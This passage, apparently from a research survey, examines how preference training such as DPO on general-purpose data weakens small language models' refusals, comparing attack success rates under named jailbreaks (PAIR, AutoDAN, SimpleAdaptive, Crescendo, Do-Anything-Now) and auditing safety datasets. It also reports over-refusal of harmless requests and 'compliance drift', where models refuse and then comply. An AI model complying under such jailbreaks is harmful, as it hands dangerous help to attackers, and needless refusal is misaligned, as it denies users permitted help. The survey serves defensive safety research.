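Across 36 comparisons (three models on twelve tests), the ASR rose after DPO in 30, fell in four and stayed the same in two. Wang and colleagues describe the SFT versions as 10% to 40% more robust in most cases. That slightly overstates the result, since the ASR rose by at least 10 percentage points in only 18 of the 36. With 70 requests, 10 points is a difference of seven answers, so chance could explain some of the smaller changes, but it is unlikely to explain MiniCPM's increase from 13 to 32 harmful answers on plain requests.

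### What the preference data rewarded

The developers of these models mostly used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from a range of models. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the common "binarized" version pairs the highest-scoring answer, labeled as chosen, with a random one of the other three, labeled as rejected. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists the qualities the pairs cover as instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. None of these measures whether an answer could hurt anyone. If one model refused a harmful request and another answered it accurately, the refusal could easily have become the rejected answer.

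*MiniCPM* (2024) reports training MiniCPM-2B with DPO, mainly on UltraFeedback, along with a private preference dataset intended to improve code and mathematics. DPO raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades answers out of ten, from 6.89 to 7.25. The developers noticed slightly lower scores on other benchmarks, but they did not measure safety in this evaluation.

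In *H2O-Danube-1.8B Technical Report*, Singer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) list three datasets for the first round of DPO on H2O-Danube-1.8B: UltraFeedback Binarized, Orca DPO Pairs and a set of mathematics pairs. A second, shorter round used about 5,000 pairs built from ranked answers in Oasst2, a collection of conversations. For H2O-Danube2-1.8B, Singer and colleagues say only that they followed the same approach, so the data were probably similar.

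Other developers have made a similar choice. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) combines UltraFeedback with MagPie, another general-purpose set. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports trying several public preference datasets and choosing UltraFeedback because it gave the most consistent gains on benchmarks, naming MT-Bench and two tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who picks preference data by these benchmarks could weaken a model's refusals without noticing, because none of them contains harmful requests.

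### Weaker refusals or better instruction-following

Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO on general-purpose data suppresses the tokens that begin a refusal. MiniCPM's results fit this explanation well. After DPO, it answered more than twice as many plain harmful requests, made without a jailbreak. These requests have no complicated prompt to follow, so the model must have become more willing to comply. Averaged over the eleven attacks, its attack success rate was 25 points above its plain-request rate before DPO and only 16 points above it afterwards. Reporting only this gap would make MiniCPM seem harder to jailbreak after DPO, even though users needed a jailbreak less often.

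H2O-Danube-1.8B, by contrast, answered about 60% of plain requests both before and after DPO, so there is no sign that DPO weakened its refusals of them. It had few refusals to lose anyway, since none of the four datasets that Singer and colleagues list for its SFT is a safety dataset. Yet its ASR under SimpleAdaptive rose from 38.6% to 70.0% after DPO. Before DPO, the attack worked less often than simply asking, which suggests that the model had trouble following the long template. The most likely explanation for the increase is that DPO taught the model to follow it. H2O-Danube2 seems to show both some weakening of refusals and some improvement in following the template, with a 10-point increase on plain requests and a 31-point increase under SimpleAdaptive.

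Wang and colleagues also read the answers and found that the DPO versions often began with a refusal and then complied, which they call "compliance drift". This fits poorly with the idea, based on work by Qi and colleagues, that safety depends almost entirely on the first few tokens. In these small models, DPO may have preserved the opening refusal but weakened what followed. It would help to know how often this happened.

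### Size, ability and resistance to attack

If better instruction-following makes attacks easier, more capable models should be more vulnerable to the attacks that are hardest to follow. Wang and colleagues tested this with rank correlations across the 59 models, where 1 means two rankings match, −1 means they are reversed and 0 means they are unrelated. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, correlated at −0.71 with ASR on plain requests. The correlation was +0.54 under Crescendo, which uses a long conversation, and +0.55 under SimpleAdaptive, which uses an elaborate template. More capable models therefore tended to refuse plain requests more often but comply more often under these two attacks.

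The number of parameters had almost no correlation with average ASR (+0.11, not statistically significant), but the trends for individual attacks ran in opposite directions. Larger models did clearly worse under AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. In the SmolLM2 family, the ASR under AutoDAN was 34.3% for the 360-million-parameter model and 61.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, an earlier study with fewer models and five attacks, found instead that the larger of its small models were safer, and that this relationship was stronger under attack than on plain requests. The two studies chose different models and attacks, and neither separates the effect of size from that of each developer's training methods, so it is hard to say which result would hold more generally.

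Wang and colleagues tested whether weak models such as MobiLlama resist complex attacks only because they can't follow them. They had another language model rate each answer's relevance to the original request from 1 to 3. The families that resisted complex attacks best gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers fell most from plain requests to attacks. Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model may also resist complex attacks only because it can't follow them. It had the lowest average attack success rate of all 59 models, 20.1%, and never gave a harmful answer under AutoDAN or SimpleAdaptive. The 1-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 87.1% of the time under AutoDAN and 92.9% under SimpleAdaptive.

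Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on two larger models as a baseline. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered 20.0% of plain requests, slightly fewer than the 22.9% for Qwen3-4B, but the average ASR was nearly the same, at 40.6% and 40.5%. SimpleAdaptive succeeded on 95.7% of requests to Qwen3-14B, and PAIR on 72.9%. StableLM-2-12B answered 18.6% of plain requests, compared with 75.7% for the 1.6-billion-parameter chat model in the same series, but SimpleAdaptive still succeeded on 94.3% of requests to the larger model. A larger model can be much better at refusing plain requests and still fail against a strong attack most of the time.

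These results complicate the case against helpfulness training, because longer pretraining or a larger network can also make a model better at following a jailbreak. No developer would give up those improvements to prevent this. The problem specific to preference data is the loss of refusals, which is large only in MiniCPM.

### How much three pairs can show

The three pairs are not really independent. H2O.ai made Danube2 by continuing to train the first Danube model, and the developers of at least two of the three models used UltraFeedback. The evidence is therefore close to a test of one preference dataset on two small model families. The largest model, MiniCPM-2B, has about 2.4 billion parameters. The pattern may not hold in larger models with more safety data in SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate on plain requests hardly changed after SFT.

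Judge error could account for part of the increase. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague answers as successes, so it might label an SFT model's reply safe if the model agreed to help but gave a useless answer, and label a fuller reply from the DPO version harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may make mistakes on low-quality answers from small models. They also describe their analysis of causes as largely observational, although this limitation applies less to the SFT and DPO pairs than to their comparisons between model families.

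These results don't count against *harmlessness* preference training, because the preference data in these pairs wasn't chosen to teach harmlessness. Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-4-mini also went through DPO, and their average ASRs of 29.1% and 27.5% are among the five lowest in the study. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used DPO on preference pairs where the safe answer was the chosen one, attack success fell by 10 to 30 points. DPO seems able to raise or lower refusal rates substantially, depending on the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues draw a similar lesson and advise developers to include safety examples in their preference data and test robustness after every training stage.

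### Similar training data and the loss of refusals

SFT on harmless data, not just preference training, can weaken refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the loss depends on how closely the original safety data resemble the later fine-tuning data. They expected refusals to be less durable when the two datasets were similar, because if a model had learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples, new training in that range would easily disturb its refusals.

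The researchers trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the model's internal activations to measure how similar each safety example was to the later training data, then made sets of the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 chosen at random. They also made sets of 1,000.

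The later training data included Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, according to a classifier released with BeaverTails. For the columns marked "plus safety", Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 3% of the later data.

| Original safety data | Before later training | After Alpaca | After Alpaca plus safety | After SAMSum | After SAMSum plus safety |
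|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 31.7 | 55.7 | 17.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 39.0 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 23.0 | 36.7 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 17.3 | 35.7 | 2.0 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 21.7 | 29.7 | 2.7 |

Training on Alpaca raised the unsafe rate by 33 to 38 points in the three models with 5,000 safety examples, while the choice between similar and dissimilar safety examples changed the final rate by only 5 points. When the later data had no safety examples, using all 7,774 examples, including the similar ones, did better than any selection of 5,000. A developer with more safety data should probably use it instead of discarding the part that resembles what users will train on.

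Hsiung and colleagues emphasise a larger difference of 10.33 points in Llama 2 13B, where later training on SAMSum left the unsafe rate at 80.3% with the most similar safety data and 70.0% with the least similar. But the models with the most similar data started with a higher average unsafe rate (16.7% compared with 10.3%), so more than half of the difference may have existed before the later training. In a few cases, the expected order also did not hold. After later training on openly harmful examples, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter model with the 5,000 least similar examples was slightly less safe than the other two. The effect of similarity is plausible, but it looks small and somewhat unreliable.

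The experiment used only SFT and tested plain requests, so it provides little direct evidence about DPO or jailbreak prompts, but it may help explain the MiniCPM result. If a few thousand safety examples can't keep a model refusing harmful requests after a round of training on ordinary instruction data, refusals learned in SFT could weaken just as easily when the model is then trained on tens of thousands of general-purpose preference pairs.

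### Whether safety examples prevent the loss

The results in the "plus safety" columns are somewhat encouraging. Making safety examples 3% of the later data kept refusals almost intact through training on SAMSum, where the unsafe rate with the random 5,000 fell from 36.7% to 3.3%. The safety examples helped less with Alpaca, where the rate fell from 41.3% to 23.0%, still more than three times the rate before the later training. The model's usefulness, measured by MT-Bench after Alpaca and by summary quality after SAMSum, did not clearly decline. Neither measure would show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

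Hsiung and colleagues tried another method that ties safe behaviour to a secret phrase, which the provider inserts whenever the model runs. With safety examples making up only 1% of the data, it cut the unsafe rate after training on Alpaca to 8.7% for the random 5,000. This could work for a company that serves a model over the internet, but it has little value for an open model because users can leave the phrase out.

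Small models that learn to reason by imitating a larger one show a similar result. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. It had an average ASR of 28.9%, and it nearly always began its reasoning about harmful requests by working out how to answer them. Two other models of the same size, trained from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Hsiung and colleagues, and such low rates could partly reflect over-refusal. But it suggests that a later training stage need not make a model lose its refusals if the data for that stage include safety examples.

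Both examples involve imitation, whereas this view is mainly about preference pairs. Meta's experiment with Llama 2 is closer because it added safety examples to the RLHF data. This raised safety scores while barely reducing helpfulness, but the scores came from Meta's own reward models. A more direct test would start from the SFT version of MiniCPM-2B and run DPO twice, once on UltraFeedback alone and once with a few thousand safety pairs added. Running the same twelve tests and an over-refusal test on both versions would show whether the safety pairs prevent the loss and whether they make the model refuse more harmless requests.

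Safety reminders in the prompt are a poor substitute for safety data in training. Wang and colleagues put reminders before and after each request. This cut the attack success rate to between 54% and 86% of its earlier value in model families that already resisted most attacks, but did little for less resistant families, including the Danube models. H2O-Danube2-1.8B-Chat's output showed some sign of the reminders but still contained harmful content.

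Even if safety pairs preserved every refusal from SFT, the model would still be vulnerable to attacks that worked on the SFT version. Before any DPO, PAIR succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests against all three SFT models. Adversarial training targets such weaknesses by repeatedly attacking a model and training it to refuse the prompts that work. Wang and colleagues applied one such method, R2D2, to three of the more vulnerable small models, using SimpleAdaptive to generate the attacks. The average ASR over the twelve tests fell from 58% to 10%, so small models can learn to resist many attacks. SimpleAdaptive stopped working, and AutoDAN and four of the gradient attacks nearly did. PAIR and PAP still succeeded about a fifth of the time, and the ASR under the multi-turn attack Crescendo hardly changed.

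## What the helpful and harmless preference data teach a model

The harmless part of the HH dataset should teach a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, but only about one in eight of its chosen answers is a refusal or a sensible warning. Developers still use the dataset widely, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) counts more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

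### What the chosen answers contain

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the harmless part of the data by hand. They read 400 conversations to define categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 chosen answers, a tenth of the total, into them. They accepted the crowdworkers' ideas of what was harmful and looked only at how the model handled the request.

They found 11.8% of the chosen answers acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternatives were worse. In one conversation, a worker posing as a detective asks about pinning a murder on a homeless man. In the chosen reply, the model asks whether the detective has any homeless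 friends he could choose instead. In the rejected reply, it suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

These percentages depend on the judgment of Chehbouni and colleagues, who labelled each conversation once. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement between the two sets of labels was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the share in each category hardly changed. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but relabelling seems unlikely to make most of the chosen answers acceptable.

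If the percentages hold across all 42,000 harmless conversations, about 5,000 of the chosen answers are acceptable and 18,000 are harmful. Five thousand good examples might be enough on their own, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first 2,000 pairs, but in the HH dataset harmful chosen answers outnumber them by almost four to one.

The workers' prompts vary just as much. Some ask about violent crime, and one asks what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't label severity, so training gives comparisons from both kinds of prompt equal weight.

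### How a comparison turns a harmful answer into the preferred one

The chosen answer is the reply that the worker judged less harmful, so when both replies were harmful, the chosen answer was harmful too. This probably happened often, because the workers were trying to provoke harmful replies.

A comparison between two harmful answers can't by itself teach a reward model that both are bad, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the comparison exactly as well as scores of −4 and −5, since both pairs give the less harmful answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

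The damage depends on the training method. SFT on the chosen answers trains a model to imitate the harmful ones. DPO on a pair of harmful answers teaches it to favour the milder one, which is an improvement but doesn't show it how to refuse. If the chosen answer is a vague robbery plan and the rejected one is a detailed plan, training might make the model's plans vaguer without making it less willing to supply one. A judge that grades how useful an answer is to the attacker would detect this change, but one that checks only for refusal would not.

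In other pairs, the preferred response is not useful. If raters choose "I don't understand the question" over a harmful answer often enough, a model may learn to say it whenever a conversation resembles those in the harmlessness data. This would stop an attacker as effectively as a refusal, but it would also frustrate people with ordinary questions on similar subjects.

### Three models trained with and without the harmless pairs

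Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from these data. They chose three older pretrained models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these lacked extensive safety training, so any refusals would probably come from the HH dataset. They trained each model with one round of SFT on the chosen answers and then two rounds of DPO on the pairs. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset and another on all of it. For a third version, they removed every pair whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", which cut the training set by about 4%.

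Each model answered every XSTest prompt 25 times. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of answers counted as refusals using a word list.

| Model | Training pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | All | 33.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT-2 large | All, without identity terms | 23.2 | 49.2 |
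| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | All | 16.0 | 44.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | All, without identity terms | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | All | 26.0 | 62.5 |
| OPT 2.7B | All, without identity terms | 21.4 | 59.3 |

Models trained only on the helpful part almost never refused. Adding the harmless part raised refusals to between 44% and 63% of harmful prompts and between 16% and 34% of harmless ones, so these pairs have a large effect despite their poor quality. The difference between the two rates, about 28 to 37 percentage points, is some evidence that the models learned to recognise harm. XSTest's harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words, so a model that reacted only to those words would probably refuse both kinds at similar rates.

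However, counting words from the list doesn't separate refusals from confusion. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on all the data and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia produced an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect the models learned to respond this way from the many useless chosen answers.

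They also had each model continue toxic sentences from the web, 25 times per sentence, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier instead of a word list. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the sentences after training on the helpful part of the data and for 16% after training on all of it. For the other two models, the share fell from 60–65% to 44–49%. The harmless pairs therefore reduced toxic text as well as increasing apologies.

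GPT-2 refused harmless prompts at very different rates depending on the demographic group mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into the same set of harmless questions. After training on all the data, GPT-2 refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, where workers often tried to provoke slurs, while "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness data. GPT-2 seems to have partly learned which groups come up in hostile conversations.

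Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered these refusals for almost every group. But GPT-2's refusals of harmful prompts on XSTest fell by 12 points, slightly more than its refusals of harmless ones. The filtering seems to have made GPT-2 refuse less overall without improving its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

This experiment used plain requests, not jailbreaks, and the models are too small and old to show how a modern model would respond to the same data. But the audit makes it more plausible that poor data, and not just a small model, explains why DPO on the HH pairs in the study by Meade and colleagues protected against GCG no better than SFT did.

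### What reward models learn from the same pairs

Bai and colleagues had already noticed a conflict between the two parts of the dataset. They trained preference models, which score answers as a reward model does, on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A preference model trained on only one kind did much worse on the other than guessing, which gets half the comparisons right. It systematically favoured the answers people had rejected.

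Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may first classify a conversation as one kind or the other, then score it by the matching standard. If so, the model learns to separate the two collections of conversations, which only roughly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A jailbreak that hides a harmful request in a coding task or a story might then be classified as a helpfulness conversation, where the more complete answer gets the higher score.

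Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar conflict in newer tests. They trained 54 reward models on the helpful part of the HH dataset, the harmless part or both, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. One test paired each XSTest prompt with a refusal and a real answer. A reward model was right if it scored the refusal higher for a harmful prompt or the answer higher for a harmless one. The models trained only on the harmless part preferred refusals almost regardless of the prompt, so they were right on 98.7% of harmful prompts and 5.8% of harmless ones.

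Little in the harmless data rewards answering, and little in the helpful data rewards refusing, so any ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones probably comes from the contrast between the two. But they also differ in subject and vocabulary. The harmless data contain more slurs and talk of crime, while the helpful data contain more recipes. These differences help explain the XSTest results for the three chat models.

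The reward model trained on both parts also failed to learn much of what the specialised models had learned from each part. Tanwar and Atanasova took the comparisons that at least one specialised model got right and measured how many the mixed model also got right. The share was 87% for refusals of offensive requests but only 43% for refusals of dangerous ones, possibly because a request for dangerous instructions looks more like an ordinary request for help than a request for insults does. The loss on dangerous requests matters more for jailbreaks, which usually seek instructions.

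Tanwar and Atanasova traced some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to the models' internal units. Nearly half of the units most active on helpful data were also among those most active on harmless data. These shared units make up less than 5% of each network. Copying their activations from the helpful model into the mixed model moved its scores in one direction, and copying them from the harmless model had the opposite effect.

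They also suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive prompts. On one test that penalises attractive but wrong answers, models trained on the harmlessness data scored 64.7% and those trained on the helpfulness data scored 22.8%. But on an easy test of ordinary answers, the harmlessness models scored 17.8% and the helpfulness models 87.4%. A reward model that just gives low ratings to eager, detailed answers would show the same pattern, so I don't expect these scores to predict resistance to jailbreaks.

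Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too readily accept a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention one, often as an unavoidable result of making models safe. A model does have to choose between the two aims when a user asks for help with a murder, but not when the user asks a harmless question about a minority group. Refusing the harmless question results from a fault in the data or the training. Later datasets and training methods give some support to this argument.

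### Separate labels for help and harm

The BeaverTails dataset addresses the limits of relative labels by also labeling each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful by the annotators' own labels, which is close to their figure for the HH dataset. A classifier trained on their audit labels marked 19% of the harmless conversations as useless, although it made many mistakes. The advantage of BeaverTails is that developers can see which preferred answers are harmful and exclude them or treat them differently.

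*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to BeaverTails with 265,000 labelled answers to 44,600 prompts. The dataset sorts harm into 19 categories and three levels of severity, from minor harm that a person can recover from without help to severe harm that affects whole groups. People and an AI model labelled the answers together, which made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. Language models wrote most of the prompts from guidelines for each category, and often added background to make them longer and more varied. Neither step was meant to disguise harmful requests.

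The dataset has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and others with a single overall preference. Ji and colleagues used both kinds to train three chat models from the Llama family that had already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows the percentage of answers after training that beat the original model's.

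| Starting model | Single preference: helpfulness | Single preference: harmlessness | Separate rankings: helpfulness | Separate rankings: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 92.5 |

Separate rankings gave better results on both aims in all three models. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because Ji and colleagues also changed the algorithm, using ordinary RLHF with the single preference and Safe RLHF with the separate rankings. The win rates also compare each model only with its own starting point, so a model could beat a very unsafe predecessor 94% of the time and still give many harmful answers.

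### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treat harmlessness as a limit that the model has to respect while it becomes as helpful as possible. They train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. For a more harmful answer y₁ and a less harmful answer y₂, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(z_2C(y_2)\big)$$

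where z is +1 for an answer that people labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it, which fixes the weakness of the HH labels. If both answers are harmful, costs of 3 and 1 add about 0.4 to the loss through these terms, while costs of −1 and −3 add about 4.4, even though the comparison term is identical.

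The chat model then trains to solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. To enforce it, Dai and colleagues subtract λ times the cost from the reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Suppose a refusal of the bank robbery request has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3, and a plan has a reward of 2 and a cost of 4. With λ at 0, the plan scores higher. Once λ passes about 0.43, the refusal does.

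Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training data. On the final test, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also preferred the final model to Alpaca, by margins equivalent to winning about 89% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

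Two further experiments support collecting separate helpfulness and safety preferences and using an adjustable λ. Workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but did much less for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the cost in place of the adjustable λ. Very low and very high weights favored one aim at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

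The fall to 2.45% is large, and people judged the responses. The test set also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it wasn't limited to plain requests from public datasets. But the same researchers had collected the training and test attacks in the same rounds, using only single messages. Nobody searched for new weaknesses in the final model as PAIR or GCG would, so the result doesn't show resistance to adaptive attacks.

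The limit also allows some harmful answers. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost below zero, but this was too difficult to enforce, so they limited the average cost. Nine safe answers with a cost of −2 and one harmful answer with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. The average also covers only prompts used in training. If a type of jailbreak is missing from those prompts, harmful answers to it don't raise λ.

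*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. The guarantee still covers only the kinds of prompts used and harm as the cost model scores it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

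### One supervised objective for both aims

Safe RLHF needs two extra models and repeated rounds of human labelling. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) combines helpfulness and harmlessness in a single loss that works directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. It ranks safe and helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful answers of little use, and finally harmful answers that are detailed and useful.

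For each pair, let y_h be the more helpful answer and y_l the less helpful one. The label I is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. Using the shift s(y), the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model, the loss is

$$\Big(s(y_h)-s(y_l)-\frac{g}{\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad g=\tfrac{3}{2}I(y_h)-\tfrac{1}{2}I(y_l)-\alpha$$

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5 and the scaling constant τ to 0.01. The target g is then 1 when only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 when both are safe, −0.5 when both are harmful, and −1 when only the less helpful answer is safe. A negative target moves the model towards the less helpful answer. If both answers to the robbery request are plans, the model therefore moves towards the less helpful plan, with a target of −0.5 instead of the −1 it would have if the less helpful answer were a refusal.

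The method was tested on Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, with 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares it with other ways of using these data. "Harmless answers" is the percentage of answers that the HarmBench classifier judged harmless on three sets of prompts, including AdvBench. "Recognition" is the average score on tests of ethics, bias and toxicity in which the model picks an answer. "Helpfulness" is the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of ordinary instructions.

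| Training | Harmless answers | Recognition | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 62.9 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 96.9 | 56.4 | 4.3 |
| DPO, both | 39.7 | 58.4 | 14.7 |
| IPO, both | 89.8 | 58.4 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with two rewards | 64.9 | 58.5 | 10.8 |
| Bi-factorial preference optimisation, both | 95.2 | 59.1 | 13.3 |

Surprisingly, DPO on both kinds of pair gave harmful answers more often than DPO on helpfulness pairs alone. Zhang and colleagues think the helpfulness data dominate when the two kinds are simply mixed. The helpfulness-only result comes from Zephyr, a released model with a different SFT mix, so the two results are only loosely comparable. But the safety pairs must be useful, since DPO on them alone gave 96.9% harmless answers.

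Mixing can't be the whole explanation either, because changing the loss function made a difference of 50 points on the same data. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely, reached 89.8%. A developer who adds safety pairs to UltraFeedback and runs ordinary DPO therefore can't assume that those pairs will preserve refusals.

Bi-factorial preference optimisation came close to safety-only DPO on harmless answers while keeping most of the helpfulness of the mixed DPO model. This supports Chehbouni and colleagues' view that much of the trade-off comes from how developers train models, though AlpacaEval doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Part of the benefit came from drawing equal numbers of helpful and safety examples in each training step. Without this balanced sampling, and with α at 0, the share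 of harmless answers fell from 92.9% to 88.8% and the helpfulness score rose from 12.8 to 15.6.

Recognition scores stayed between 56% and 59% while the share of harmless answers ranged from 40% to 97%, and safety-only DPO had the lowest recognition score. Preference training seems to have changed how the models responded to harm much more than how well they could identify it. However, the recognition tests cover social bias, moral judgements and toxicity, so they may not show an improvement in recognising dangerous requests.

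Zhang and colleagues also trained Zephyr further. They gave it 9,000 harmful prompts and kept about 1,500 that drew harmful answers. Training on these raised the model's share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO on the same data raised it to 74.4%. Helpfulness scores rose slightly with both methods. The HarmBench classifier both selected the training prompts and judged the final answers, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes.

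### From safety labels to jailbreak resistance

The win rates of Ji and colleagues and the main tests of Zhang and colleagues don't measure success under a named jailbreak. The most relevant result for this kind of data comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose Llama 3.1 8B model resisted disguised requests much better after ORPO on BeaverTails. That model still refused about a third of the harmless requests in XSTest, roughly the same share as GPT-2 after training on the whole HH dataset.

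Better labels may partly explain why BeaverTails helped there while the HH pairs did not help in Meade and colleagues' study, but the two studies also used very different models and attacks. ORPO partly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so some of the improvement may not have depended on the rejected answers.

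## Whether preference optimisation adds protection beyond supervised examples

Preference training usually brings new prompts, more data and another round of testing, any of which could make a model harder to jailbreak. To find out what the preference objective itself contributes, researchers can test a model just before and after the preference stage, or train copies on the same data with different objectives. So far, both kinds of test suggest that ordinary DPO adds little protection beyond good supervised safety examples and can undo part of their effect.

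### Safety scores at each stage of Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the model weights after every stage of the *Tülu 3* recipe. The recipe starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

They ran six safety tests on each version and used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals. The HarmBench requests are undisguised. Do-Anything-Now puts HarmBench requests inside persona templates, JailbreakTrigger uses 13 kinds of attack, and the WildJailbreak test has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each version handled correctly by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. It leaves out WildGuardTest, on which every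 version scored above 98%.

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (HarmBench) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
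| Average of all six | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

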